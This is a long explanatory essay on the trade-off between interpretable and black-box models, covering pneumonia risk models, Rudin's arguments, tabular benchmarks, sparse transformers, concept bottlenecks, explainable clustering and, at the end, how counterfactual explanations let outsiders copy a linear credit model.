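One way to get reliable explanations is to train a model simple enough to read, but its predictions may be worse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s in which researchers knowingly took that risk. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

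Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they were ahead by about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

A rule from a third, less accurate system that produced readable if-then rules worried them. It said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The hospitals needed to know who would die without the usual care, but the data only covered patients who had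 received it. Hospitals relying on a model that followed the data could have sent asthmatic patients home because intensive care had saved earlier ones.

The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that the team could see and change.

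Test scores would not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because the held-out patients had received the same kind of care. The rule improved predictions for them too, just as the word "Posting" had helped the newsgroup classifier.

### One curve per feature

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used generalised additive models, which have this form:

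g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve for one feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

A doctor can read each contribution off its curve. Age contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those aged 85 or over. The difference of 0.6 means that, with everything else equal, the older patient's odds of dying are about 1.8 times as high.

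Some effects depend on a second feature. Among patients with cancer, risk was highest for the youngest, while among other patients it rose with age. No single age curve can show both patterns, so Caruana and colleagues also allowed pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. Their algorithm fits the single curves first, ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error, and keeps the best few. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. Explainable boosting machines, used in several later comparisons, are models of this kind.

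The team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and nearly 200,000 patients for training. The table gives each model's AUC on held-out patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
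| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairwise terms came first on one task and nearly tied for first on the other. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on the pneumonia data, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model. On this dataset, choosing a readable model therefore meant giving up about 0.02 of AUC in the 1990s and almost nothing by 2015. Much of the improvement came from the flexible curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact measurements with ranges chosen by doctors, as the 1990s team had done for logistic regression, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

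The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The rule-based system had not revealed these patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing, which is the kind of hidden problem the 1990s team had worried about.

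Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) points out in later slides that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

Even a readable model can be hard to understand. The model for hospital returns has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues listed only the six that added most to each of three patients' risk. A single curve can also be confusing. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset recorded normal rates as 0, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. But the shape led the researchers to discover this quirk of the data, which they could easily have missed with a black box.

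### When a sum of curves must fail

On some data, an additive model is certain to lose accuracy. Suppose that the correct label is 1 exactly when two yes-no features differ, and that all four combinations are equally common. Write s(a, b) for the model's score when the features have the values a and b. For any sum of two curves,

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

because each side contains the baseline twice and each of the four curve values once. To classify every case correctly, the model would need both scores on the right to be above the threshold and neither score on the left to be. The right side would then be larger than the left, which is impossible. An additive model therefore gets at most three of the four cases right, for instance by predicting 1 whenever either feature is 1.

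When the label is 1 only if two binary features differ, a model that adds one curve per feature has an AUC of exactly 0.5 over the four possible cases, no better than chance, whatever its curves. Any curve that raises one positive case above a negative one lowers the other positive case below the other negative one by the same amount. Adding a pairwise term that contributes a point when the features differ lets the model get all four cases right. But if there are three features and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, a model with no terms beyond pairwise ones gets at most seven of the eight cases right.

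With two yes-no features, an additive model fails only when the effect of one feature reverses depending on the other, as the effect of age did for patients with and without cancer. It can still reproduce some rules that combine features in other ways. The example lender approves an income of at least 60, or an income of at least 40 with a debt of at most 10. An additive model matches this exactly if it gives 0 points for an income below 40, 1 point from 40 and 2 points from 60, adds 1 point for a debt of at most 10, and approves anyone with 2 points or more. Logistic regression cannot match it if debt has no upper limit, because any weight against debt would refuse someone with an income of 60 and enough debt, and without one the model would ignore debt.

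### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Caruana's example shows that an interpretable model can be safer than its test score suggests. Rudin goes further and argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations, if an interpretable model performs as well. One reason is that the explanations can be unfaithful, but Rudin also describes practical problems that would remain even if they were accurate.

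Decision-makers often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, a score used in American courts, does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know that it is missing from the score. With a readable formula, they could see the omission and judge how much to adjust the score.

A complicated score also makes data errors hard to notice. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file.

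Rudin compares COMPAS with a model made of three rules. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules that best balances errors against length, and can prove that no other list does better on the training data. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models were similarly accurate.

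Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful features. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they give every algorithm the same fixed table.

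Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, and choosing meaningful features requires knowledge of the subject. Rudin considers the effort worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces a well-known American credit score, invited researchers to predict loan defaults and explain their predictions. According to Rudin, the organisers expected entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*.

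Their model divides the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and the age of the applicant's accounts. Within each group, a table assigns points to each feature according to its value. An applicant whose external risk rating is 63 or lower, for example, gets 1.799 points towards default, while one rated 81 or higher gets −1.094. The model converts each group's points into a probability of default, then combines the ten in a weighted sum to get the final probability. Chen and colleagues could also force a feature's points to change in only one direction, so that a better rating never counts against an applicant.

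The model was about as accurate as the standard black boxes, averaged over five random splits of the data. It won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. Local explanations of such a model can be short and still reliable. For one applicant, the team's explanation is, in effect, that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data with a risk rating below 63 and a credit-use figure above 73.

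The team that built the model also ran the comparison, so the result is less independent than a prize might suggest. The data also suited an interpretable model because FICO had already prepared meaningful features. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to publish a model like theirs.

### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin explains such results with the argument she uses against Breiman, that where chance plays a large part, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She calls the set of models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

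The earlier example with two yes-no features shows how noise narrows the gap between a simple model and the best one. Without noise, the correct rule is right 100% of the time and the best additive model 75%. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule is right 60% of the time. The additive model is right 60% of the time for three of the four combinations of features and 40% for the fourth, or 55% overall. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 5, and on a test set of 100 people the additive model would match or beat the correct rule nearly one time in five.

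Loan defaults and re-arrests depend heavily on events that no lender or court can foresee, so this argument may well explain why simple models do well there. But Rudin presents it as a plausible hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset. Noise also doesn't remove the gap in the example, however many people are in the test set.

### Comparisons that find little or no gap

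Several studies that compare readable models with ordinary black boxes support Rudin. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared additive models with a random forest and boosted trees on ten datasets from fields such as health care, criminal justice and finance. Explainable boosting was among the best methods on average, and the top four additive methods had AUCs within 0.2% of each other. However, each boosted tree was limited to three questions, so the boosted trees may not have been the strongest black box to compare against.

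In a larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. The 68,500 runs included an extensive search for good settings. The paper found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box may still have won on some of the datasets.

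Results on insurance data are similar. In *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024), explainable boosting did slightly better than ordinary gradient boosting. CatBoost, another black box, seemed to have an advantage on datasets where some columns have many categories, which is common in insurance.

The choice among interpretable models can matter as much as the choice between them and black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting classes, on 216 datasets. For numbers, explainable boosting ranked first and plain linear formulas ranked near the bottom. For classes, explainable boosting had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study includes no black boxes, so it cannot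 measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. It does show that using a linear formula to represent all interpretable models will often exaggerate that loss, at least when predicting numbers.

Rudin objected that Breiman had compared random forests with trees grown by rules of thumb. Billa and colleagues also tested this objection, by comparing such trees with trees from an algorithm that searches for the best one. The optimised trees were smaller and easier to read, but they took about a hundred times as long to train and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The test therefore did not show that Breiman had underestimated how accurate a single tree can be.

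### Comparisons that find a gap

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) found that a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression, the interpretable benchmark, at predicting loan defaults, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734. The data came from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. Part of the difference may come from logistic regression's assumption of straight-line effects. An additive model might have recovered some of it, as one did for pneumonia.

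The TabArena benchmark is a broader test. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept only 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tasks without a real application. Rudin had suspected that many published gaps between methods arise because researchers tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly. To avoid this, Erickson and colleagues tried up to 200 settings per model and, where possible, agreed the range of settings with the model's developers. They did the same for explainable boosting.

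TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win 91% of its comparisons, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction, but explainable boosting, an interpretable model, now scores 1,292 and by the Elo formula should beat the default random forest about 84% of the time. The best model, a black box, scores 1,569 and should beat explainable boosting about 83% of the time.

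Elo counts wins without regard to their size. Another measure, improvability, compares a model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. It averaged 14.4% for explainable boosting and 6.4% for the highest-rated model. For illustration, if error is 1 − AUC and the best model on a dataset has an AUC of 0.80, those averages would correspond to AUCs of about 0.77 for explainable boosting and 0.79 for the highest-rated model.

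The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained, usually on a huge number of other tables. For a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. In the overall TabArena ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the foundation model TabFM leads with 1,883 points, 400 more than a tuned combination of boosted trees. *TabFM* (2026) reports that the model also won 72.1% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, a system that takes up to four hours to combine many models.

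*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) shows how large the differences can be in its improvability figures for the 13 TabArena datasets where the task is to predict a number.

| Model | Average gap to the best model on each dataset |
|---|---|
| TabFM, default settings | 1.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 9.0% |
| Random forest, default settings | 15.9% |
| Linear formula, default settings | 40.0% |

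This comparison includes no additive models, and Elo scores from different rankings are not comparable, so it does not show how far explainable boosting now trails. But the gap has grown since 2025 unless additive models have improved about as quickly as the leading models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) said that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, which is harder to defend now that foundation models regularly beat well-tuned trees.

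### Why the studies disagree

The studies compare different readable models with different black boxes. Alcarva's logistic regression is a weaker readable model than explainable boosting, and a random forest is a weaker black box than TabFM. The performance gap is smallest when studies compare a modern additive model with ordinary black boxes, and largest when they compare a plain linear formula with a foundation model.

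The size of the gap also depends on the data. Much of the evidence for small gaps comes from noisy yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan defaults, with carefully prepared features. Differences between models seem larger when the task is to predict a number, as Billa and colleagues found even among interpretable models. The choice of measure can also make the same results look different. A model that always wins by 0.001 of AUC would have an enormous Elo lead but would appear tied with its rivals on average AUC.

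In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether general properties of the 51 TabArena datasets were related to the performance gaps between kinds of models. They found one association with the gap between foundation models and the rest that held up under their statistical checks, but it did not help predict the gap on datasets they had left out. They found none that held up for the gap between neural networks and trees. They did not study interpretable models separately, but their results suggest that a lender or hospital will have to train both an interpretable model and a black box on its own data to find out whether it needs the black box.

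### What a small AUC difference is worth

An AUC difference of 0.058, as in Alcarva's study, is hard to judge until somebody converts it into loans. AUC alone doesn't say how many mistakes a lender makes at a particular threshold, so the conversion needs an assumption. Suppose that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of the same width, with the defaulters' average d standard deviations higher. Then

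AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Logistic regression's AUC of 0.734 gives d = 0.88, and the network's 0.792 gives d = 1.15.

Of the 20,000 applicants, 3,040 defaulted. If the lender refused the 4,000 applicants a model rated riskiest, it would turn away about 1,360 of the defaulters using logistic regression and about 1,610 using the network. With the network, the lender would therefore avoid roughly 250 more defaults and approve 250 more people who would repay. If each default cost €4,000, it would save about €1 million.

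The network benefited some applicants more than others. Alcarva compared the approval rates of a disadvantaged group and other applicants, using a ratio that equals 1 when the rates are the same. The ratio was already low with logistic regression, at 0.67, and fell to 0.58 with the network. A training method designed to reduce the disparity raised the ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765, still well above that of logistic regression.

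The same calculation works for pneumonia. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and treats at home the half that a model ranks as lower risk, and that 10.86% of the 10,000 die, as in the data. With logistic regression (AUC 0.843), about 105 of those deaths would be among the patients sent home. With the best additive model (0.858), there would be about 90. On the other 1990s dataset, assuming the same death rate, there would be about 190 with logistic regression (AUC 0.77) and 90 with the neural network (0.86). Admission would not have saved all of these patients, but the difference of 100 deaths per 10,000 patients shows how much the team may have given up when it rejected the network.

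The calculation relies on deaths under the care that patients actually received, so it counts asthmatic patients as safe to send home and leaves out the danger that made the team reject the network. Nobody knew how many other groups the network would have put at risk in this way, so the team had to weigh a measurable loss against an unknown one. Grote and Buchholz reserve the word "trade-off" for hard choices like this, in which each option is better in some respect and none is best in all. Caruana and colleagues' additive model largely removed the conflict on the dataset they reanalysed, because it was about as accurate as the network and doctors could inspect it.

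Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations look for such a model. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under the milder rule, a bank could still use a network with an AUC of 0.792, but it would also have to publish logistic regression's 0.734, and regulators could ask whether it had tried a better interpretable model.

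## Readable language models and clusterings: where the constraint costs performance

The readable models for pneumonia and credit start from columns that people chose because they matter, such as age or income. A language model starts from raw text and has to learn its own features. Its builders can inspect every number in it, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and the network may spread one idea across many neurons. An interpretable language model therefore needs readable features as well as a readable way of combining them.

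In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models whose parts are easier to trace and examined how much performance the models lost as a result.

### Cutting most of the connections

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and other layers process each token on its own. For each token, the layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, whose entries are called channels. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every channel, and training adjusts the weight of each connection.

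Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each weight update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and usually fell over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread one concept across hundreds of neurons.

To measure readability, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible next tokens each. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone, called a circuit. The search freezes as many neurons and channels as it can at their average values, as long as the rest still reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. A model counts as more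 readable if its circuits have fewer connections on average.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

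Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a long nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand, even though the team had picked the tasks that looked simplest. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable.

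### What the sparse models cost

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The larger network has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron.

A sparse model can therefore predict as well as a dense one if it is large enough. In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predicted equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If computation were the only expense, training a sparse model to match a dense one that cost €10,000 would cost €1 million to €10 million.

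Part of the problem is hardware, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for this work perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

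OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around this inefficiency: more efficient training, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The dense model keeps its full ability, but the sparse one becomes a surrogate, and somebody has to check how faithfully it represents the dense one.

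### Whether small circuits describe the model

Fidelity can be a problem even without a second model, because researchers use a separate method, pruning, to reduce the trained network to a circuit. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense models. About 10 nodes were enough to choose "he" or "she" to match a name.

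Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, so the pruning probably created the behaviour by selectively deleting parts of the model.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences about a man and a woman, where picking the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Someone who studied such a circuit would learn a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

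Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori concedes that using averages may give more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name then needed about 100 nodes. This criticism applies to the pruning and does not settle whether sparse training itself makes models more readable.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this without looking for circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if restoring the weight there recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules,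 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had rules that reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one from Drori. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

### A proved price for readable clusters

A better training method could reduce the extra computation that sparse models need. For clustering, a much simpler problem, mathematicians have proved how much a readability requirement can worsen the result, whatever method is used.

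Clustering sorts items into groups without using labels, as a shop might group its customers. The k-medians method chooses k centres and assigns each item to one of them, to minimise the total distance from items to their centres. Distance here is the sum of the differences in each feature. The border between two groups may depend on all the features at once, which makes it hard to describe.

A readable clustering has to get its groups from a small decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the k endpoints is one group, so five groups need four questions. In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) define the price of explainability as the objective value of the best tree divided by that of the best unrestricted clustering, where lower values are better, for the dataset where this ratio is highest.

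Suppose ten customers each answer five yes-no questions. Five say yes to one question each, a different one for each customer, and no to the rest. The other five say no to one question each and yes to the rest. The best two groups are the mostly-no and mostly-yes customers, with "all no" and "all yes" as centres. Every customer differs from their centre in one answer, for a total of 10 differences.

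A tree with two endpoints splits customers on only one question. Any question puts one mostly-yes customer in the "no" group and one mostly-no customer in the "yes" group. These two each differ from their new group's centre in four answers, and the other eight customers each differ from theirs in one. The differences total 8 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 16, which is 1.6 times the total for the best clustering. With 100 questions and 200 customers in the same pattern, the ratio is 1.98.

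Gupta and colleagues proved that for k-medians the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

| Number of groups (k) | The best tree costs at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 times the best clustering |
| 5 | 3.08 times |
| 10 | 3.83 times |
| 100 | 6.18 times |

The sum comes from a simple algorithm that starts with the best unrestricted clustering and picks random thresholds that separate centres still in the same branch, until every centre has its own endpoint. In the worst case, an item lies at distance 1 from its own centre and at a huge distance D from all the others, each in a different direction. While m of the other centres remain in its branch, the next threshold separates the item from its own centre with a probability of about 1/(mD). The item would then be assigned to a centre at distance D, so this risk adds D × 1/(mD) = 1/m to its expected distance from its assigned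 centre. As the algorithm removes the other centres, m falls from k − 1 to 1, which gives the sum above. The difficult part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

They also proved that for large k, there are datasets on which every possible tree has at least about ln k times the clustering error of the best clustering. The upper bound grows at the same rate, so no algorithm could improve on it much in the worst case. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case ratio is much higher, growing at least in proportion to k.

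Gupta and colleagues note that the loss on real data is often smaller than in the worst case. The loss also depends on what counts as readable. *SpEx* (2025), which presents another method for building such trees, describes a more flexible kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly but is arguably harder to understand. In the customer example, the shop could add a column with each customer's number of yes answers, and one question about that column would separate the two groups perfectly. The tree performed poorly only because membership depended a little on every answer and no single column recorded the total.

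### Naming the features first

Concept bottleneck models try to supply such columns for photographs. One part of the network scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "black wing", and a second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a wrong score.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on 200 bird species with 112 concepts. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5% in identifying species. The bottleneck model's error rate was 24.0% when they trained its two parts separately and 19.9% when they trained them together, which allows the concept scores to shift in ways that help identify the species. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Its typical error in grading arthritis was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network.

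The ten concepts for knees, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, are the signs that radiologists use to assign the grade. For birds, the list leaves out much of what distinguishes one species from another. Requiring a readable form lowers performance only slightly when a short list of nameable features contains nearly everything the answer depends on, but lowers it substantially when the answer depends on many faint cues or on features that have no name. Noise may hide the difference between simple and complex models of loan defaults, but it hides less of the difference for birds, because a clear photograph is usually enough to identify the species.

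For the same bird dataset, the first reported gap probably understates how much accuracy the constraint loses. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave several classifiers the concepts that a person had marked in each photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5% of the species. Published concept models exceed 70%, so much of their accuracy must come from something other than those concepts. In the usual version of the data, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a model that recognises a species by its head can fill in the wing colour even when the wing is hidden.

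The 37.5% is not a strict limit, since only one person labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels can't record everything an image shows. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. This suggests the scores had contained a lot of information from other parts of the image.

In some newer designs, the concept names make almost no difference to accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and still got more than 85% accuracy on photographs from 100 classes. These designs compute the concepts with one linear formula and the answer with another. The two formulas amount to a single linear one, so training can ignore what the concepts mean. Tapli and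 colleagues put a non-linear step between them, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. They then recovered some of the lost accuracy through distillation, which trains the concept model to also imitate a black box's outputs.

Another remedy is to add a side channel, which lets the model use information that the named concepts don't capture. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes several such designs. They can raise accuracy, but part of each prediction then comes from information a reader can't inspect.

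*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts automatically. It starts with a large pool of patterns from inside an existing network and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with a black box. People or software then name the chosen patterns. The resulting models stayed close to the black box's accuracy on six image and two text datasets, often with only a few dozen concepts. However, users do not choose the concepts, and a person still has to check that each name fits.

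### Whether better training can lower the price

The company Guide Labs makes the strongest claim that language models can be readable with little loss of performance. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a layer of concepts just before its output. More than 33,000 of the concepts have names, and software labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

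They trained smaller models with and without this layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows, so the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged within about 10% of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training.

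Steerling-8B is also readable in a more limited sense than the sparse models. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word, but the transformer that computes the concept scores is still a black box. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts, but their measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that connects images with text. A version trained to use sparse, more readable features performed about as well as the ordinary one. In a large model, the sparse version had 14% more parameters in the part that processes images, and it is unclear how much of its performance comes from the extra parameters.

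Better methods can reduce the performance loss caused by inefficient training or a poor choice of concepts, but they can't remove the loss caused by the readable form itself, such as the ln k in clustering. Gao and colleagues have no such bound for language models, but they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

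## Copying a credit model through its counterfactual explanations

Outsiders can use accurate explanations of a model to build a copy of it, a practice researchers call model extraction. They need only the model's answers, and counterfactual explanations are unusually informative answers. With a good copy, they can test as many invented applications as they like without paying for predictions.

### What one answer reveals

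A plain refusal shows that an applicant is on the refused side of the decision boundary, but not how far away the boundary is or in which direction. A counterfactual also gives a point on or near the boundary, which someone with only yes-or-no answers would have to find by trial and error.

Suppose a lender scores two features, x and y, and approves anyone for whom 3x + 4y is at least 12. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 7, so the lender refuses. The nearest approved point in straight-line distance is (1.6, 1.8), which scores exactly 12. If an outsider knows that the boundary is a straight line and that the lender reports the nearest point, this one answer gives away the whole rule. The shortest route from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. The route here goes 0.6 along x and 0.8 along y, so the boundary must be

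0.6(x − 1.6) + 0.8(y − 1.8) = 0

Multiplying by 5 gives 3x + 4y = 12, the lender's own formula.

The answer reveals less if the lender measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, as Wachter and colleagues do after rescaling them. A unit of y is worth 4 points and a unit of x only 3, so the smallest change that gains 5 points is to raise y by 1.25. The answer is now (1, 2.25), which gives the outsider one point on the boundary but not its slope. The outsider can infer that y counts at least as much as x. But the answer is also consistent with a lender that ignores x and approves everyone with a y of at least 2.25. That rule would refuse an applicant at (4, 1), whom the real lender approves. A second answer can reveal the slope. The nearest approved point to (0, 0) is (0, 3), and only one line passes through both (0, 3) and (1, 2.25).

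*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results. One counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear model if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the measure adds up the changes, p + 1 well-chosen answers are enough for a model with p features, so a model with the 23 features of the FICO challenge needs 24. The results also cover logistic regression. They assume that every answer is exactly the nearest point, that features can take any value, and that the outsider knows how the lender measures distance. These conditions may not hold for a real lender.

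One answer can reveal so much only because the outsider knows the model is linear. Günther and colleagues showed that most kinds of explanation are informative about other cases only if people know the model is simple. That knowledge therefore makes an explanation useful to both applicants and competitors.

### Copying a neural network with 1,000 queries

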